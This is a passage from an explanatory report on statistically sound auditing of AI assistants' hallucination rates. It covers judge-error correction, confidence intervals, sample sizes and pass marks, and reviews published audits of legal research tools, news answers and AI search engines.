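*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for automated judges. It defines sensitivity as the share of correct answers that the judge passes, which is the reverse of the convention used here. Anyone who copies a judge's figures from another study has to check which definition that study used.

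### Why the judge needs testing on the same product

An auditor could save money by reusing a judge's sensitivity and specificity measured on another product. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that this can work even if the two products have different error rates, provided the judge grades both equally well. That is a strong assumption, since in Valjakka and colleagues' data, GPT-5.4 with the same instructions had a specificity of 91% on answers from Gemma-2-9B and 73% on answers from Mistral-7B. For the bank, a difference of two percentage points in specificity would move the corrected rate from 3% to 0.3%.

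*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured the same problem on university-level questions. It scored judges by adding sensitivity and specificity and subtracting one, which gives 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. This score is also the denominator of the correction formula, so when it is small, any error in the numerator is greatly magnified. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models ranked the less accurate one higher with high confidence.

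The bank's auditor must therefore validate its judge on human-graded answers from the bank's own assistant, and should repeat this after a material change to the assistant or a new version of the judge. When hallucinations are rare, most of the human grading should go to correct answers, because the corrected rate depends mainly on the judge's specificity. The estimate will still be rough, since among 200 correct replies, 96% and 94% specificity differ by only four false alarms (eight versus 12).

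Uncertainty about the judge also belongs in the final confidence interval, the range of true error rates reasonably compatible with the evidence. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate the variance of the corrected rate roughly as follows, before some adjustments for small samples:

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + r² × Se(1 − Se)/a + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/b] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here f is the flagged rate among n replies and r is the corrected rate. Se is sensitivity, measured on a wrong answers, and Sp is specificity, measured on b correct ones. Suppose the bank's auditor measured them on 50 wrong and 200 correct answers. The approximate 95% intervals are:

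| Calculation | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate, with no correction | 6.25% | 3.9% to 8.6% |
| Corrected rate, treating the judge's accuracy as known exactly | 3.0% | 0% to 6.1% |
| Corrected rate, including uncertainty about the judge | 3.0% | 0% to 7.6% |

The first interval does not contain the true rate of 3%. Having the judge grade more replies would help only a little. If the judge graded all 50,000 and flagged the same share, the last interval would still run from 0% to about 6.5%, because the auditor would know no more about the judge's accuracy.

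It may be better to have people grade the product's answers directly than to use their grades to correct an automated judge's estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues compare the two approaches using the same number of human grades. By their formula, at a true error rate of 3%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 97% on both before the corrected estimate became more precise than human grading alone. The bank's auditor has only 400 short replies to check, so people should grade all of them.

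If people rechecked only the flagged replies, they would miss the two errors that the judge passed, and they would probably still miss both if they also checked 50 randomly chosen passed replies.

### Combining human and machine grades

Prediction-powered inference uses both kinds of grade. People grade a small random sample, and a judge grades the same sample plus a much larger one. The human grades provide the estimate, and the judge's grades adjust it for the chance that the small sample was unusually easy or hard:

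estimated rate = human rate in the small sample + w × (judge's rate in the large sample − judge's rate in the small sample)

The weight w sets how much the judge's grades affect the estimate. Any constant bias in the judge cancels out because the formula uses only the difference between the judge's two rates. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased, and that a suitable weight makes it at least as precise as the human sample alone.

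Suppose the bank's auditor collects another 5,000 replies and the judge flags 350 (7%) of them. In the original 400, people found hallucinations in 3% of replies and the judge flagged 6.25%. The extra replies seem slightly harder than the first 400, so the estimate should rise. For this judge, the best weight to give the difference between the two flag rates is about 0.35, so the new estimate is 3% + 0.35 × (7% − 6.25%), or about 3.3%.

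With that weight, the judge improves precision modestly: combined with the 400 human grades, it gives an estimate about as precise as 540 human grades would alone. A weight of 1 would make the estimate less precise than using only the 400 human grades, because the judge's false alarms would add more noise than information. A judge with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would raise the equivalent number of human grades to about 1,100.

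The method works only if both samples come from the same population of questions. If people graded mostly complaints while the judge graded ordinary traffic, the judge's rates would differ between the samples for reasons other than chance. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the estimate can then be biased, even if the judge is equally accurate on both samples. Most versions also assume that nobody uses earlier results to choose what to grade next, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). The bank's auditor should therefore select the replies for human grading at random before running the judge. Later human checks of extra replies that the judge flagged can help the vendor fix errors, but the auditor should leave them out of this calculation.

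## How many answers must be checked

People graded all 400 replies in a random sample from the bank assistant and found 12 hallucinations, or 3%. Even if every grade is right, the true rate across the month's 50,000 replies could be higher or lower, because a different random sample would probably have contained a different number of hallucinations.

### The interval around 3%

Suppose exactly 1,500 of the 50,000 replies are wrong. An auditor who draws 400 at random should expect 12 errors, but will find exactly 12 only about one time in nine. About 95% of such samples will contain between 6 and 18 errors. Because of this variation, called sampling error, careful auditors of the same assistant could report error rates anywhere from 1.5% to 4.5%.

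A real auditor has to work backwards, from the sample to the unknown true rate. A method from 1927, the Wilson interval, finds the lowest and highest true rates that fit reasonably well with the sample. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the agency's online statistics handbook, gives the formula:

limits = [e + z²/2n ± z × √(e(1 − e)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here e is the measured error rate, n is the number of replies checked, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the bank, the formula gives (0.0348 ± 0.0174) ÷ 1.0096, or 1.7% to 5.2%. Twelve errors would be surprisingly many if the true rate were below 1.7%, and surprisingly few if it were above 5.2%. The range amounts to about 860 to 2,600 wrong replies a month.

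The 95% means that if many auditors each drew a random sample and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for chance differences in which answers are sampled, not for grading mistakes, an outdated price list or a later change to the product.

Many reports use a simpler formula, e ± 1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n), which gives 1.3% to 4.7% for the bank. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this approach for language models, arguing that evaluations are experiments and should use the same statistics as other sciences. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) objects that the formula is unreliable in small samples. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When a product makes no errors in the test, the formula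 gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which wrongly rules out any errors in future. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The bank's auditor should use one of these because only 12 of the 400 replies contained errors.

Checking more replies narrows the interval, but slowly:

| Replies checked | Errors found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| 400 | 12 | 1.7% to 5.2% |
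| 1,600 | 48 | 2.3% to 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 2.7% to 3.4% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many replies. The share of traffic checked hardly matters. A sample of 400 is 0.8% of the bank's monthly replies, but it would be almost exactly as informative if the bank had five million replies a month.

The interval also has to use the same denominator as the rate. For the error rate among attempted answers (12 of 300, or 4%), the interval is 2.3% to 6.9%. A stratified sample needs a different calculation that includes the weights.

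An auditor should also state which questions the interval covers. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is less certain and has a wider interval, because the choice of questions adds random variation. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on similar questions in general. The bank needs the wider interval because it cares about its customers' questions, not just those in the test.

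NIST also demonstrates a statistical model that separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. This often gives narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions, and NIST had results from 22 AI models. The bank's auditor has one reply per question from one product, so it can't separate the two kinds of variation, and the Wilson interval is enough.

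Official guidance lets auditors decide how many answers to check. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for third-party evaluators by NAAIMES, an international network that includes the US, the UK and the EU, tells them to balance statistical power against budget.

### What finding no severe errors shows

Three of the 12 wrong answers were severe. Suppose the vendor tries to fix the cause, and the auditor then finds no severe errors in a new random sample of 400 replies. The vendor would like to say the problem is gone.

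The auditor can work out how high the severe error rate could still be. If the true rate is p, each reply has a 1 − p chance of being free of severe errors, and the chance that n independent replies are all free of them is (1 − p)^n. The auditor looks for the rate at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

1. (1 − p)^n = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n

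This is known as the rule of three. For 400 replies the upper bound is 3/400, or 0.75%, which would mean 375 severe errors in 50,000 replies. The first sample happened to have the same error rate (three in 400). If that was the true rate and the vendor's fix had done nothing, the new sample would still have had a 5% chance of containing no severe errors.

The 3 applies only to 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on early medical trials, recommends a formula that also covers other confidence levels. At 99%, the bound is about 4.6/n, or 1.15% for the bank. These bounds are one-sided, so they limit only how high the rate could be. For no errors in 400, the upper end of a two-sided 95% Wilson interval is 0.95%, compared with 0.75% for the one-sided 95% bound, so an auditor should specify which it used.

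Used in reverse, the rule gives the number of replies an auditor must check to support a claim about rare errors. The last row matters in practice because Pieces Technologies, which sells AI to hospitals, advertised a severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000.

| Claimed maximum rate | Severe errors a month at that rate | Replies needed if none has a severe error | Replies needed if one does |
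|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | About 300 | About 470 |
| 0.1% | 50 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | One every two months | About 300,000 | About 470,000 |

To support the last claim, the bank's auditor would have to check six months of traffic without finding a severe error. The assistant would also have to stay the same throughout that time, which is unlikely.

The same rule applies to subgroups. Only 40 of the 400 questions were unusual, so finding no severe errors in the answers to them would leave an upper bound of about 7% on the rate of severe errors for unusual questions.

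How much a clean result shows also depends on how well the graders detect errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, advises readers of a "no serious adverse effects" claim to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thorough their detection methods were. If the bank's graders recognise only 80% of severe errors, checking 400 replies is like checking 320 perfectly, and the bound rises from 0.75% to about 0.94%.

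### When answers are not independent

These calculations assume that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong reply makes another no more or less likely. That assumption fails if the auditor saves work by choosing 100 topics and asking four questions about each. If the bank's document on cash withdrawals is out of date, the assistant may get all four withdrawal questions wrong.

The within-topic correlation, ρ, measures how strongly errors on the same topic tend to occur together. At 0, the replies are independent, and at 1, the assistant gets either every question on a topic right or every one wrong. If the overall error rate is 3% and the correlation is 0.3, finding one wrong reply on a topic raises the chance of an error in another reply on that topic from 3% to about 32%.

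Survey statisticians use the correlation to calculate the design effect, where m is the number of questions per topic:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9

Dividing 400 by 1.9 gives an effective sample size of about 210, meaning the 400 graded replies provide only as much information as 210 independent ones would. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples*, published by Statistics Canada, adapts the Wilson interval to samples like this. Using 210 in place of 400 widens the bank's interval to 1.4–6.3%. If severe errors clustered in the same way, a sample with none would leave an upper bound of roughly 1.4% on the severe error rate.

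Clustering can matter much more than this. Miller found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard error, which determines an interval's width, on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. On a maths test that repeats each question in many languages, the standard error became 1.9 times as large, so an auditor who translates 40 questions into ten languages doesn't have 400 independent questions.

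Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the effect of shared templates by repeatedly drawing sets of 100 maths problems from a pool in which many problems used the same template with different details. When each problem in a set came from a different template, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across sets. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points. Intervals that ignored the shared templates stayed about the same width, and with ten templates only 51% of them contained the model's score on the full pool.

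The correlation was about 0.74 for the maths templates but only 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software project, so 0.3 is a guess for the bank. Its auditor could estimate the correlation from an earlier audit. Qiu found that results from ten earlier coding systems predicted the effect for a typical new one to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. The predictions were less reliable for individual systems.

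The bank's auditor drew its 400 questions individually, so its main result doesn't need this correction, but its rate per claim does because the 1,500 claims came from only 300 replies.

### Detecting a change between two tests

When the auditor tests the assistant again, the measured rate will almost certainly differ a little from the first. To decide whether the product has changed, the auditor has to choose how often to accept reporting a change that didn't happen and how often to accept missing one that did. With a significance level of 5%, the auditor will wrongly report a change 5% of the time when nothing has changed. With power of 80%, the auditor will detect a change of a stated size 80% of the time and miss it the other 20%.

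For two separate random samples, the number of replies needed in each is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power, and p₁ and p₂ are the old and new error rates.

| Rise in error rate | Replies needed in each round |
|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | About 140 |
| 3% to 7.4% | About 400 |
| 1% to 2% | About 2,300 |
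| 3% to 4% | About 5,300 |

With two rounds of 400 replies, the bank can therefore reliably detect an increase from a 3% error rate only if the rate more than doubles. The audit would usually miss a rise from 3% to 4%, which would mean 500 more wrong replies a month, so a report of "no significant change" after 400 replies is weak evidence that the product is as good as before.

Asking the same questions in both rounds makes the comparison more precise, because neither round can get easier questions by chance. Miller recommends this paired comparison and gives an example in which it reduces the variance by a third. He calculates that even with pairing, detecting a three-point difference between two models takes about 1,000 questions under fairly typical assumptions.

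In the March retest, the new model corrected six errors and introduced four. If the two models were equally good, each of these ten changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Ten tosses split six to four or more unevenly about 75% of the time, so the fall in the error rate is little evidence of improvement. Six new errors and no corrections would be stronger evidence of a decline, because six tosses all land the same way only about 3% of the time.

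### Selective reporting

The more comparisons an auditor runs, the more likely it is to find an apparent change in the error rate by chance. If it compares the error rates on 20 independent topics with the January results, testing each at the 5% significance level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. With four quarterly tests at the same level, the chance over a year is 19%.

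The vendor can exploit chance in the other direction. Suppose the 400 questions cover 20 topics with 20 questions each, and the true error rate is 3% on all of them. Each topic has a 54% chance of showing no errors, so the vendor can expect perfect scores on about 11. If overdrafts were one of them, it could truthfully advertise "no errors found on overdrafts", although 20 correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 14%.

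A vendor can also get a better result by repeating the whole test. If the true error rate is 3%, one audit of 400 replies has a 15% chance of finding eight errors or fewer, which is a rate of 2% or less. A vendor that commissions five audits and publishes only the best has a 56% chance of getting a rate that low to advertise, and nothing in the published audit would look wrong.

The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 topics must meet a level of 0.25%. This limits false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect, which is a serious problem when each topic has only 20 questions. The bank's auditor would do better to name one main result before the test and treat a poor result on a single topic as a reason to test that topic again with new questions. The bank should also ask the vendor how many other audits it has commissioned.

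### Setting a pass mark

Suppose the bank will accept the assistant only if its hallucination rate is below 5%. The measured rate is 3%, but the 95% interval goes up to 5.2%, so the assistant fails if the whole interval must be below 5%. NIST's handbook explains how to calculate a one-sided limit instead, which for 95% confidence means replacing 1.96 with 1.645 in the formula. The upper limit then falls to 4.7% and the assistant passes. Both calculations are legitimate, so the contract has to specify one before anybody sees the result.

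The contract must also specify whether an inconclusive result counts as a pass or a failure. In an example from NIST, 26 of 200 sampled items (13%) are defective, and the requirement is at most 10%. The lower confidence limit is 9.6%, and the same method gives an upper limit of 17%, so the sample doesn't prove that the process breaks the requirement or that it meets it. A bank that wants evidence of safety should require the upper limit to be below its maximum error rate.

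With any pass mark, an auditor may accept a bad product or reject a good one. The table shows how often an assistant would pass if it were allowed at most 12 or at most 20 errors in a sample of 400 answers. Twelve is the highest limit that keeps the chance of accepting a product with a 5% error rate below one in 20. Twenty is 5% of the sample.

| True hallucination rate | Chance of passing if the limit is 12 errors | Chance of passing if the limit is 20 errors |
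|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | Over 99% |
| 3% | 58% | 99% |
| 4% | 19% | 87% |
| 5% | 4% | 56% |
| 7% | Under 1% | 7% |

The strict rule protects the bank's customers, but it would reject an assistant with a true rate of 3% about 42% of the time, and the vendor would reasonably complain. The lenient rule would accept an assistant with a true rate of 5% more often than not. With 400 replies, the bank can reduce one kind of mistake only by making the other more common. Checking about 830 replies would let it accept an assistant at 3% about 90% of the time and reject one at 5% about 95% of the time.

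The trade-off is worse for severe errors. Suppose the bank required 3,000 replies without a severe error, to support a maximum rate of 0.1%. An assistant with a true rate of 0.05%, half that maximum, would fail 78% of the time.

### Other ways to find rare errors

Targeted sampling concentrates on questions where a severe error is most likely or would do the most harm. If 1,000 of the bank's monthly questions are about lost or stolen cards, the auditor could test a random 300 of them. If none of the replies contained a severe error, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1%, or about ten severe errors a month on that topic. To establish the same monthly limit across all traffic, the auditor would need 15,000 replies without a severe error. However, the 300 replies provide no evidence about severe errors on topics the auditor did not think to target.

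Monitoring can cover far more replies than an audit. An automated judge with the accuracy assumed earlier would flag about 3,100 of the 50,000 replies each month, but about 1,900 of the flagged replies would contain no error. If there were 50 severe errors and the judge caught them at the same rate as other errors, reviewers who read every flagged reply would find about 40 and miss the other ten or so.

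The bank could instead have people check 100 random replies every week. If they found no severe errors in a year, the upper bound on the severe error rate would fall to about 0.06%. That bound would apply only to the average over every version of the assistant that ran that year, and the checks could miss a dangerous fault in the newest version if it had been live for only a week.

Monitoring practice is still immature. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, found a lack of trusted standards. Workshop participants worried about how to review logs without invading users' privacy, and one described uncertainty in monitoring results as "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

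Incident reports and complaints can reveal errors that no tester imagined, but they are a poor way to estimate how common those errors are. A customer who acts on a false answer may never discover that it was false, and many who do won't complain. If the bank confirms five complaints in a month, it knows only that there were at least five errors. If one affected customer in 20 complains, there were about 100 errors. Public databases of AI incidents have further problems. Rao and colleagues note that each uses its own criteria, and a workshop participant said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

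Drug regulators have dealt with the same problem for longer. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. If a side effect appears only in reports made after a drug goes on sale, the guidance favours applying the rule of three to the earlier trials. The result is an upper bound that depends on the size of the trials, so it can make a very rare side effect look more common than it is.

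A complaint is most useful to the bank as a lead. If a customer says the assistant told them they could wait to report a stolen card, the auditor can search the logs for similar questions, test a random sample and estimate how often the assistant gives that advice.

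## What published independent audits have found

The bank's audit is invented, but researchers, journalists and testing companies have published real ones. The best-documented audits cover legal research tools, AI assistants' answers about the news, and AI search tools. The testers mostly had access only to what customers see, not to logs or internal records.

### Legal research tools in 2024

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the US, began selling AI research assistants in late 2023 that retrieve documents from the companies' legal databases and use them to write answers. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues found that neither company had published clear evidence for these claims, so they tested the products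 themselves in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). A journal published the study in 2025, but the answers date from March to May 2024, so the hallucination rates describe the products as they were then.

The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, registered 202 questions before the test so that they couldn't later pick the ones the products got wrong. Most were general research questions or questions whose answers depended on the date or jurisdiction. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. LexisNexis's terms forbid automated access, and the researchers pasted every question into the products by hand, opening a new chat each time.

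Three people with legal expertise shared the grading. A fourth regraded 48 responses without seeing the first grades and gave the same grade to 85% of them (a kappa of 0.77). A response counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claims. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
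|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | About 18% | Just under half |

With 202 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the hallucination rate is about 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI and 27% to 40% for Westlaw, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Answer length may explain some of the difference, since Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219.

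Many of the errors were hard to spot. Westlaw's assistant described a Supreme Court ruling as the opposite of what the court had decided. Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri law as in force and linked to a real case in which the state's supreme court had struck the law down. LexisNexis could still call the citation "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense that the link led to a real document.

### The dispute over access

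The first version of the results covered Ask Practical Law AI instead of Westlaw's assistant, because Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the assistant. Ask Practical Law AI answers only from practice guides by the company's own lawyers and cannot search case law, which led to a dispute over whether the researchers had tested the right product.

The objection is partly fair, because the narrower library explains much of the product's 62% incomplete rate. But Thomson Reuters marketed the guides for general legal research, and its refusal had kept the better-suited product out of the test.

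Thomson Reuters granted access after the first results came out, and the researchers tested Westlaw's assistant on their questions in late May. The assistant hallucinated nearly twice as often as the product they had tested in its place. The company's earlier refusal to grant access had therefore made it look better on hallucinations but worse on the share of questions answered.

LexisNexis released a second generation of its product after the test and wrote that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". The study does not cover that version. Lexis+ AI's answers were already changing during the test.

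Magesh and colleagues do not present their rates as estimates of how often lawyers receive false answers, because they deliberately chose difficult questions and only the companies know what lawyers actually ask. The study found that all three products hallucinated less than OpenAI's GPT-4, but this is weak evidence about how much retrieval helps. GPT-4 had no documents to work from, and the researchers told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably encouraged it to guess.

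### Later tests of legal tools

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. Accuracy made up half of each score and required an answer to be substantively correct, with no incorrect elements. In a press release on Business Wire, Alexi advertised 80% accuracy, compared with 71% for the lawyers.

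An answer could presumably fail by missing the point of the question as well as by hallucinating, so the remaining 20% is not a hallucination rate. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025), the four AI products' overall scores were within four points of each other. A result of 80% on 200 questions has a margin of error of five to six points, so the test gives little reason to prefer one of these products to another.

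The test also can't show whether the 2024 leaders have improved. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders are missing. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but then did not want its results published. A vendor that can withdraw after seeing its score has much the same advantage as one that commissions five audits and publishes the best.

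Thomson Reuters took part in an earlier Vals report, in February 2025, with its CoCounsel product. That report covered tasks such as summarising documents but left legal research for later.

### News answers from AI assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much larger audit with the BBC, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. The questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", came from real searches.

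The broadcasters removed the assistants' names, and 271 journalists then graded 2,709 responses for accuracy, sourcing and context. They also checked whether each response separated opinion from fact and whether it added opinions that readers might attribute to the broadcaster. An accuracy problem was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

| Assistant | Responses | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
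|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 681 | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 678 | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 675 | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 675 | 76% | 72% |
| All four | 2,709 | 45% | 31% |

The 45% figure includes responses whose only significant issue was that they gave no sources or too little context, so Reuters (2025) was not quite right to report that assistants "misrepresent news content in nearly half their responses". Only 20% of responses had a significant accuracy problem, and the four assistants were all between 18% and 22%. Of the responses that drew on a participating broadcaster's content, 15% misrepresented it through significant inaccuracies.

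Many inaccuracies came from old information. In late May, three of the assistants told at least one broadcaster that Francis was still pope, although he had died in April. Copilot made this error in a reply that also gave the date of his death. Copilot also told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing an article from 2006.

The broadcasters are independent of the AI companies but not neutral, because they compete with the assistants for audiences and their report calls on regulators to act. Hiding the assistants' names kept journalists from favouring one company, but it could not stop them from being strict with all four. The broadcasters' project teams also rechecked every significant issue, which mainly catches issues flagged by mistake.

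Another weakness is that the 2,709 responses answer only 30 questions. If the responses were independent, the 95% interval around 45% would be about 43% to 47%. But the rate of significant issues varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing issues, it was 48% for "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and 9% for a question about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. A different set of 30 questions could easily have moved the overall rate by more than two percentage points.

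The wording of the questions may also have led assistants to credit a broadcaster for things it hadn't reported. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few ordinary users would write.

### Whether the news assistants have improved

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Between the two tests, the share of responses with a significant issue in the BBC's own results fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. That is a large drop, but the first test used paid versions of three of the assistants, and the second had fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle less well. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, a difference that could be due to chance.

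The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* notes that Reuters asked the AI companies for comment. The companies could fairly have objected that the results were already becoming outdated. By the time the study came out in October, ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, although Gemini's default model had not changed.

EBU (2025) announced that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, the EBU was still relying on the October 2025 figures when it called for AI companies to be held accountable for accuracy (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

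The US broadcaster NPR, which had taken part in the EBU study, ran a different test in August 2026 with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They turned false narratives from China, Iran and Russia into 30 questions for six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the example "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", about a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had shelled. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

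This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the problems the EBU found have gone away. The NPR test measures whether a chatbot rejects a false premise. A chatbot could do that 30 times out of 30 and still misquote a minister or cite an article that doesn't support its answer.

### AI search tools

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine AI search engines and "deep research" agents from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and You.com. AI search engines look up web pages and write an answer with links, while deep research agents do the same in many steps and produce a longer report. Most of the researchers worked at Salesforce AI Research. One worked at Microsoft, whose Copilot was among the products tested, although Copilot's poor results show no sign of favouritism.

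The researchers used browser scripts to put 303 questions to the public version of each product. Of these, 168 were slanted debate questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. GPT-5 then set aside statements that did not help answer the question and checked each remaining statement against the sources listed with the answer.

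The audit counted a statement as unsupported if none of the listed sources backed it, so the results measure groundedness, not factual accuracy. They date from August 2025.

| System | Unsupported statements | Citations that support the statement | Relevant statements per answer (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 124 |
| Gemini, deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 3 |
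| GPT-5, web search | 58.9% | 31.4% | 14 |
| You.com, deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 24 |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 5 |
| Perplexity, deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 7 |

The ordinary search modes of Copilot, Perplexity and You.com did better than their research modes. The paper reports that between 23% and 47% of statements from You.com and Perplexity were unsupported.

The main criticism of the study concerns its grader, GPT-5. Two people checked 100 of GPT-5's judgements about whether sources supported statements, and the correlation between their judgements and GPT-5's was only 0.62. If half of those statements were supported, and GPT-5 missed real support as often as it saw support that wasn't there, it got about one in five wrong. Readers can't tell from a correlation which mistake was more common, so they can't correct the study's rates. GPT-5 also graded its own answers,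 and its deep research mode came out best, so a bias towards its own answers may have contributed to the result.

Venkit and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a language model is a limitation and explain that grading everything by hand would have cost too much. They could have had people grade a random sample. At the $25 an hour they paid, and assuming two minutes per judgement, 1,000 judgements would have cost about $830.

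The filtering for relevance is also questionable. GPT-5 set aside about 88% of the statements in Gemini's reports as irrelevant, leaving about three per answer. The paper describes irrelevant statements as typically introductions and conclusions, but these probably don't make up that much of a research report. Gemini may have strayed from the question, as the paper suggests, or GPT-5 may have discarded statements that it should have checked.

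Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It mentions about 80,000 judgements about sources, but checking every statement against every source in GPT-5's deep research answers alone would take more than 500,000. It gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another. The companies might have caught such problems, but the main text includes no comments from them.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

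| Audit | Questions | Graders | What counted as an error | Headline rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | 202 difficult legal questions | People with legal expertise | A false statement, or a source that does not support the claim | 17% to 33% of responses |
| EBU and BBC | 30 popular news questions, in 14 languages | 271 journalists | A significant problem with accuracy, sourcing, context or opinion | 45% of responses |
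| Venkit and colleagues | 303 debate and expert questions | GPT-5 | A statement that no listed source supports | 12.5% to 97.5% of relevant statements |
| The bank's auditor (invented) | 400 random customer questions | Two people and an adjudicator | A claim that is false or that the product's sources do not support | 3% of responses |

The rates in the last column don't show that legal tools are more reliable than news assistants, or that the bank's assistant is the most reliable, because every other column also differs. The news broadcasters counted missing context as an error and left out refusals. By those rules, the bank's rate would be 9%, and if errors were counted by statement, as in the search audit, it would be 1%.

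Even audits of the same companies' products can disagree. Both the news audit and the search audit checked whether sources supported the answers, and both covered these four brands:

| Brand | News audit: responses with a significant sourcing issue | Search audit: unsupported statements in research mode |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 15% | 97.5% |
| Copilot | 15% | 90.2% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 12.5% |
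| Gemini | 72% | 53.6% |

Perplexity and Copilot tied for first place in one audit and took the last two places in the other. The news audit used the free default versions, while the other audit's search results came from research modes that write longer reports. ChatGPT also ran on a different model in each audit. Journalists graded one set of answers and GPT-5 graded the other, so nobody can tell how much of the reversal came from the products. A buyer who wants to know which product is better at citing sources needs a test in which every product gets the same questions and is graded the same way.

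### What vendors' own figures had left out

The legal study's difficult questions make it a poor guide to how often lawyers see errors, but they were well suited to testing claims that a product does not make up facts. A single confirmed false answer refutes such a claim, however unusual the question. The study also had to define "hallucination" before counting any, which the marketing often had not done. Two Thomson Reuters executives had used the word differently, one for invented cases and the other for any plausible but false response.

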